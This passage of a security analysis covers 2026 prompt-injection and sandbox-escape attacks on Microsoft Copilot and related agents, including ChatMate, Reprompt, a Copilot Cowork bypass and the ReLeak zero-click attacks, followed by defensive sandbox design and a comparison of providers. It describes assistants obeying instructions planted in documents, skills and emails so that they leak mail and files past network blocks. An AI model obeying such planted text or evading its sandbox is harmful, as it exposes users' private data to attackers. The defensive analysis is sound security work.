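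Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik Zero Labs, told the news site SiliconANGLE that an attacker could have gained control of hundreds or thousands of files, or many more, depending on how much the organisation stored (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*). The study supports this only for files that one victim's Copilot could read, though in some organisations that is a very large number. It does not show an attacker moving from one employee's assistant to another's. Rubrik sells data security products, including controls for AI agents, so it benefits if customers interpret the danger as broadly as possible.

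### Varonis's earlier attack

Before Lahav, Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) demonstrated an attacker steering Copilot Personal, the consumer version, step by step. The attack began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, which opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in. Copilot then repeatedly contacted the attacker's server, which replied each time with a new instruction based on what Copilot had just revealed. The exchange could continue after the victim closed the chat.

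Reprompt used an intended feature of consumer Copilot, its ability to fetch web pages, to carry both the stolen data and the next instruction, so it didn't involve a sandbox escape. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* dates Microsoft's fix to January 14, 2026, less than a month before Lahav reported the Copilot flaws. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June Varonis announced a similar one against Copilot's search tool for businesses.

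Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first documented case of remote prompt execution, a category Rubrik named. Lahav is more careful, acknowledging that Reprompt's control loop is closely related and that adaptive remote control had appeared before. Lahav considers ChatMate new because a person could type any prompt and read Copilot's complete answer, and because the channel came from a sandbox escape rather than a web feature.

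The first difference seems fairly small, since Varonis's server could also choose each question after seeing the last answer. The second matters more to a provider. ChatMate shows that the code interpreter can provide an outside connection if its host is on the internet. In that case, restricting the assistant's ability to fetch web pages, which might have seemed enough after Reprompt, is not sufficient.

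### Microsoft's fixes and the advisory

Lahav reported the root flaw in the sandbox and the file-name flaw in the host service to Microsoft on February 10, 2026. Microsoft fixed the root flaw on March 19 and the file-name flaw in mid-April. Villamil, relying on the interview with Hladik, dates the patch to mid-March, but that fits only the root flaw. Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty for the host escape, whereas Eye Security had received no money for becoming root in Copilot's sandbox.

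The host escape is listed as CVE-2026-32193 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Microsoft published its advisory on June 9, about eight weeks after the fix and about eight weeks before Lahav's full account. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits Lahav and confirms the main point, that code in a container could take control of the host through a service that lacked authentication.

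Lahav counts five flaws and four affected products: AKS, Container Apps, dynamic sessions and Copilot. The advisory covers only one of the flaws, path traversal, and lists only one product, AKS, so a company searching Microsoft's advisories for Copilot would not have found this one.

The list is narrower for a practical reason. Microsoft runs Copilot and dynamic sessions itself and could repair them without its customers' help. AKS customers decide when their hosts move to a new system image, so they had to act, and the advisory marks customer action as required. Telling people what to update serves AKS customers well, but it is less useful to a Copilot customer who wants to know whether their company's mail was ever at risk.

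Severity scores can also be misleading here. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale, and Microsoft separately rated it "Critical". The 8.8 is for an attacker who can already run code on the machine with few rights and needs no help from a user. If the attack didn't cross a security boundary and the other inputs stayed the same, the standard formula would give 7.8.

The 8.8 score covers only the step from the container to the host. It leaves out the victim's mail, which the attacker reached by steering Copilot, and the difficulty of getting a victim to upload a document and Copilot to follow its instructions. The score therefore doesn't measure how likely ChatMate was or how much a Copilot customer could have lost.

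Microsoft judged exploitation unlikely and listed no known attacks. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the day after the advisory came out. CISA also recorded no exploitation and considered the attack hard to automate, but rated its technical impact as total.

### Which other Azure customers were exposed?

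According to the advisory, an attack on an AKS customer requires an untrusted container that shares the host's network. Operators have to choose that setting, and most applications don't need it. Lahav adds that the host must have image streaming switched on. Microsoft made this feature generally available in July, after the fix, according to the *Release Notes* (2026) for AKS, so relatively few AKS customers were probably using it while the flaw was open.

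Lahav also warns of attackers who can't run code in a container. If an application on such a host has a server-side request forgery flaw, an attacker may be able to make the application contact the host service. Lahav writes that any such flaw could lead to control of the host.

"Any" is probably too strong. Many request forgery flaws let the attacker choose the address but not the type of request, and an attacker who can read from the host service may not be able to change its settings. Lahav's escape also relied on files that code in the sandbox had prepared beforehand, so an attacker who could only trigger web requests would have needed another way to prepare them. The warning is still reasonable for applications with more serious request flaws, and it shows why even a service reachable only from its own machine needs authentication.

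### Copilot's other leaks in 2026

Microsoft's repairs closed this route to the host, but Copilot might still follow instructions in a document or a program's output. Hladik said in Villamil's article that the same general technique could work against other assistants. If an assistant has no outbound connection, an attacker can still plant instructions but can't see the answers or use them to choose the next question. An attacker therefore needs outbound access to hold a conversation with a victim's assistant, and researchers found more such access in Microsoft's products that year.

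Copilot Cowork is a separate agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 data. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw that let code in Cowork's sandbox get around the network block without escaping to the host. In the demonstration, the victim used a Skill (a package of instructions and scripts) from the internet. One of its scripts produced the document comparison the victim wanted and also connected to the attacker's server.

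The attacker could then run commands in the sandbox and read the victim's Outlook mail through services connected to the agent. In ChatMate the attacker had to send each request through the model, but here the commands went straight to the sandbox. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because it stopped only the agent's turn and left background programs running. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19.

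In December, Cato Networks, another security company, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, calls them "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open anything. A malicious email stays in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary question from the user. These attacks require less from the victim than ChatMate's demonstration, in which the victim had to upload a document.

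AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three routes between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks using them. According to the report, a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox had also failed. If this was the same sandbox that Lahav studied, an attacker could have sent data out of it without root or access to the host.

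## How can a provider limit the damage from a compromised sandbox?

A provider can plan for a compromised sandbox by assuming that hostile code already runs in it as root, and then asking what must still be true. Suppose the buyer's company has built a spreadsheet assistant on a rented code interpreter, and a supplier's hidden instruction has made the model run the supplier's code. The company would still want five things to hold:

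- The code can reach only the files that this task needs.
- It cannot reach the host or another tenant's sandbox.
- It cannot send anything to the supplier.
- It cannot use the buyer's mail, storage or other accounts.
- Somebody can find out afterwards what it did.

No single measure secures all five. In describing the sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic explains that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. Without network limits, hostile code can send out whatever it can read, and without file limits, it can escape the sandbox by tampering with files and then reach the network.

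### A fresh sandbox for each session

If the provider creates a new sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards, hostile code can't persist after the session ends or read files from earlier sessions. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, which covers the part of AgentCore that runs agents, says that AWS terminates the whole microVM after each session and clears its memory.

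The longer a session lasts, the more files an attacker can then reach. If the buyer opens three files each working day, a sandbox that lasts two weeks collects 30 files, and code hidden in the first can read the other 29 as they arrive. If the provider used a new sandbox for each file, the code could read only the file it came in.

Starting a new sandbox is inexpensive and usually quick. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists a price of $0.05 per hour with a five-minute minimum, after 1,550 free hours a month. At that rate, 1,000 containers used for five minutes each cost about $4.17. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) reports an average start time of half a second across 1,000 of Google's sandboxes, although Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* warns that another Google product can take up to two minutes from a cold start. The larger drawback is for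 the user, because a new sandbox doesn't have the data they had loaded in memory or the files from earlier sessions.

Providers also sell sandboxes that can keep their state between sessions. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* describes disposable sessions alongside a newer product, still in preview, that can save a sandbox's state and restore it later. Restoring the state also restores anything an attacker left in it. In Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, packages that an agent installs stay in the saved environment, so a tampered package would still be there the next time the environment is used.

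### A separate kernel and distrustful host services

A separate kernel, whether gVisor's or a microVM's, prevents sandboxed code from exploiting most flaws in the host's kernel, but it slows system calls or uses more memory. It doesn't protect a host service that accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Lahav used such a service to get from Copilot's sandbox to its host. Every service that the sandbox can reach should therefore authenticate its callers.

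Authentication offers limited protection in a compromised sandbox, because an attacker with root access can read any key stored there. The key should therefore be of little use if stolen. In its advice to developers who supply their own sandboxes, OpenAI describes a key that can only connect an environment to its service, and tells developers to expect that generated code can read it.

In AWS's AgentCore Runtime, the server that manages a session's storage and lifetime runs inside the same microVM as the customer's code. Hostile code could use the server to disrupt the session or open a shell, but AWS says it contains no code critical to the service and cannot reach other sessions. Taking over the server gives an attacker almost nothing beyond what root access already provides. With this design, the provider's systems outside the microVM must not trust what the server reports.

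### Outbound rules for every route

Blocking direct connections leaves name lookups, package services, shared storage and the host's own connection, and researchers have got data out by all four.

AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for agents, uses a DNS firewall with two modes. In observation mode it only logs lookups of unapproved domain names, and in enforcement mode it blocks them. A company might sensibly start with observation to learn which names its programs use, but until it switches to enforcement, the firewall will record a leak through DNS without stopping it.

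A package service should let sandboxes download public packages but not store data that other sandboxes can read. A storage rule should allow access only to the company's own bucket, not the whole storage service. The host needs its own list of allowed destinations, limited to the systems that manage it and supply its images.

The list of permitted hosts for OpenAI's hosted sandboxes accepts no wildcards, and if a listed site redirects to another host, that host needs its own entry. A saved template can also carry a network policy that later sessions may narrow but not widen, so a developer using the template can't loosen the limits an administrator set. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, *Agent internet access* describes a further option that allows only the types of web request meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request's address can still contain data, which whoever runs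 the permitted site can read.

Strict network rules break jobs whenever somebody forgets an entry, and they can also slow jobs down. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* warns that connecting to a private network may make sessions take longer to start, and lists several network settings the customer must configure correctly.

### Credentials and tools outside the sandbox

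The safest choice for the customer is still to attach no execution role and have its own application copy each file into the sandbox. Google's managed agents instead give the sandbox a token limited to the directories the developer configured. Microsoft disables cloud identities inside sessions by default and urges anyone who turns them on to use "extreme caution".

When the code has to call another service, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the secret key to approved requests. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Cowork's original design similarly kept credentials outside the virtual machine, in the keychain of the user's computer.

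With a broker, hostile code never receives the key and can't use it elsewhere, but it can still send requests through the broker. If the broker adds the key for the company's ordering system and allows new orders, the hostile code can place one, so the broker has to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

In recent versions of Anthropic's product, code in the sandbox can call other tools that the developer has supplied. A price-lookup tool, for example, should take the user's identity from the login, which the sandbox can't change. If it trusted a supplier number sent by the code, the code could get any supplier's prices. AWS offers a gateway that applies rules outside the agent's environment, but warns that a caller who can reach the agent directly bypasses all the rules.

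An identity check doesn't stop planted requests that run with the buyer's own permissions, as in ChatMate. To stop those, the company would need a narrower rule, such as blocking access to mail during any task that opens an outsider's file, though the buyer could then no longer use mail in those tasks.

### Output, quotas and logs

The orchestrator should treat anything the sandbox prints as untrusted. Park recommends checking data in both directions and making output fit an expected format before passing it on. If the orchestrator expects an average order value, it can accept 240 and reject a sentence. This prevents an attacker from using that output to instruct the model to search the buyer's mail, but the number could still be false. Most output from a general-purpose interpreter can't be restricted this tightly, because the model needs error messages and tables of text.

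Quotas limit the resources hostile code can consume. The supplier's booby-trapped forecast has almost five billion rows, so a single column of eight-byte numbers would take about 40 gigabytes of memory, far more than the roughly five gigabytes in Anthropic's container. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets developers choose up to 64 gigabytes, which would hold the column, but the developer would pay a higher rate.

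Time limits also restrict how long a planted program can wait for new documents. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* lists a default limit of 15 minutes, which customers can extend to eight hours. Park suggests restricting background programs as well, which would have stopped the one that replaced links in users' documents.

An attacker with root access can delete or falsify any log inside the sandbox, so the useful records are the ones kept outside it: the orchestrator's copy of the code, the storage service's list of files read, and the DNS resolver's list of names looked up. For AgentCore Runtime, AWS records who made a call in one log and the command in another, with a shared request number to match them. Microsoft's code interpreter sessions write nothing to the customer's logs in Log Analytics, Microsoft's log service, so the customer's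 application has to record the requests and results.

Logs of submitted code can contain sensitive data. If the model pastes prices from a spreadsheet into a program, the log of that program contains the prices, and the company must protect it like the spreadsheet. The log also won't show what a planted program did later on instructions from outside.

### Which measures would stop the supplier?

| Stage of the attack | What would stop it | What would only reveal it |
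|---|---|---|
| The model runs the supplier's code | Nothing reliably, though the safety layer makes it less likely | The orchestrator's record of the code |
| The code changes a rival's price list in the same session | A separate sandbox for each supplier's file | Comparison with an original kept outside |
| The code reads the other 59 suppliers' files in storage | No execution role, or one limited to this supplier's file | The storage service's log |
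| The code attacks the host | A separate kernel, and host services that check their callers | Crashes and alerts on the host |
| The code sends prices to the supplier | Outbound rules on the sandbox, its resolver and the host | Network and name-lookup logs |
| Printed text asks the model to search the buyer's mail | A check outside the sandbox that forbids mail for this task | The log of tool calls |
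| The code uses up memory or processor time | Quotas | The bill |

The second row is awkward because a buyer comparing two price lists needs both in one place. The company could open each supplier's file in its own sandbox, accept only order numbers and prices from each, and compare them in a third. No supplier's code would then run in the same sandbox as a rival's file. This takes three sandboxes instead of one and suits only jobs the company can plan in advance. A supplier's code could still misstate that supplier's own prices, but the buyer can check them against the original quote.

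### What do the providers promise now?

Providers make their clearest promises about the products they rent to developers, and their own chatbots may work differently. For example, Anthropic's tool for developers has no internet access, while the sandbox in its Claude app could connect only to a list of permitted domains in 2025.

AWS's *Resource management* describes a ready-made AgentCore interpreter with the most restrictive settings, and custom ones for which the customer chooses the network mode. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* describes a sandbox with no network access. OpenAI's developer reference lists two network policies for Code Interpreter: blocking all access or allowing only approved domains.

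| Product | Isolation, as the provider describes it | Outbound access | How long files or state can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | "Fully sandboxed virtual machine" | Blocked or limited to a list | 20 minutes without use |
| OpenAI hosted agent sandboxes | A separate workspace for each session | Open by default | Eligible for deletion after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
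| Anthropic code execution tool | "Full isolation" from the host and other containers | None | 30 days |
| Google Cloud code execution | An isolated, managed sandbox | None | 14 days, adjustable |
| Google Cloud Run sandboxes (preview) | A sandbox inside the customer's own running service | Blocked by default | Until the run ends |
| Microsoft code interpreter sessions | A Hyper-V boundary around each session | Blocked by default | Until an idle limit set by the customer |
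| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | A microVM for each session | S3 only in Sandbox mode, wider in the other modes | 15 minutes by default, eight hours at most |

OpenAI's hosted agent sandboxes have open network access by default, which suits an agent that has to fetch code and documents but is a poor choice for analysing a spreadsheet from an untrusted source.

Google's Cloud Run sandboxes hide the service's environment variables and block the metadata server, but they let code read the service's own files so that it can use the installed packages. If a developer had stored a key in one of those files, code in the sandbox could apparently read it.

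Customers can test the last two columns themselves by leaving a file behind and trying connections and lookups. They can't test most of the isolation column, because outsiders can't confirm that the hosts have the latest fixes, that the provider clears memory, or that a compromised host would have no route to the internet. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says outside auditors regularly test the company's side, which is better evidence than a promise. Testing is still worthwhile where possible, as the name lookups from AWS's Sandbox mode showed.

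### Packages, storage and connected accounts

Several of these measures remove features that customers pay for. Anthropic's tool and Google's code execution sandbox allow only the packages already installed, which prevents the model from installing a malicious package but also rules out any job that needs a different one. OpenAI lets developers list packages, with fixed versions, that its hosted sandboxes install before the agent starts. A company that controls its own network could go further by installing the packages, closing the network and only then opening the supplier's file. The model could then no longer fetch a package that nobody had foreseen, and fixing the version doesn't help if that version was already malicious.

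Storage access is harder to give up. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that access to S3 from Sandbox mode was a key customer requirement. Copying files directly into the sandbox avoids the need for S3, but AWS limits such uploads to 100 megabytes, compared with five gigabytes through S3. The buyer's 412 rows fit easily, but a retailer's transaction history might not. The retailer could copy the file into a bucket that holds nothing else and limit the role to that bucket, though this takes some extra work and storage.

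Connected accounts are the hardest case. The buyer may want the assistant to compare the spreadsheet with offers received by email. The assistant could collect the offers and lose its access to mail before opening the supplier's file. An instruction planted in the file could then no longer start a new mail search, but the offers would already be in the conversation, and the model might copy them into the sandbox. The provider would still need effective outbound rules to keep them there.

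### Who is responsible for what?

For AgentCore Runtime, AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure, the microVMs and fixes to the operating system's kernel. The customer is responsible for the agent's code and packages, permissions, network settings, defending against prompt injection, and matching sessions to users.

AWS and Microsoft both leave it to the customer's application to check which user a session belongs to. If the buyer's company named its sessions after supplier numbers and accepted the name from the user's browser, supplier 17 could ask for supplier 18's session and read its files, even if the sandbox worked perfectly. Microsoft advises unpredictable names, and it tells developers never to give users the token that opens sessions, because one token works for every session in the pool.

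This division of responsibility mostly makes sense, because the company can't inspect AWS's hosts and AWS can't know which of the company's files an assistant needs. But it also makes the customer responsible for prompt injection, which nobody can reliably prevent, including the companies that train the models. The customer can still limit what an attacker gains from a successful injection.

Providers also choose the defaults and write the descriptions that customers rely on. A company that attaches a broad role has made a mistake, but AWS shares the blame if its toolkit created the role. If a company chose a mode because the provider described it as isolated, the company made no mistake.

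An employee who uses ChatGPT or Copilot directly has far fewer choices than a company that rents an interpreter. The employee can decide which files to upload and, where the employer allows it, which accounts to connect. The provider controls the kernel, the host, the outbound network rules and the logs.
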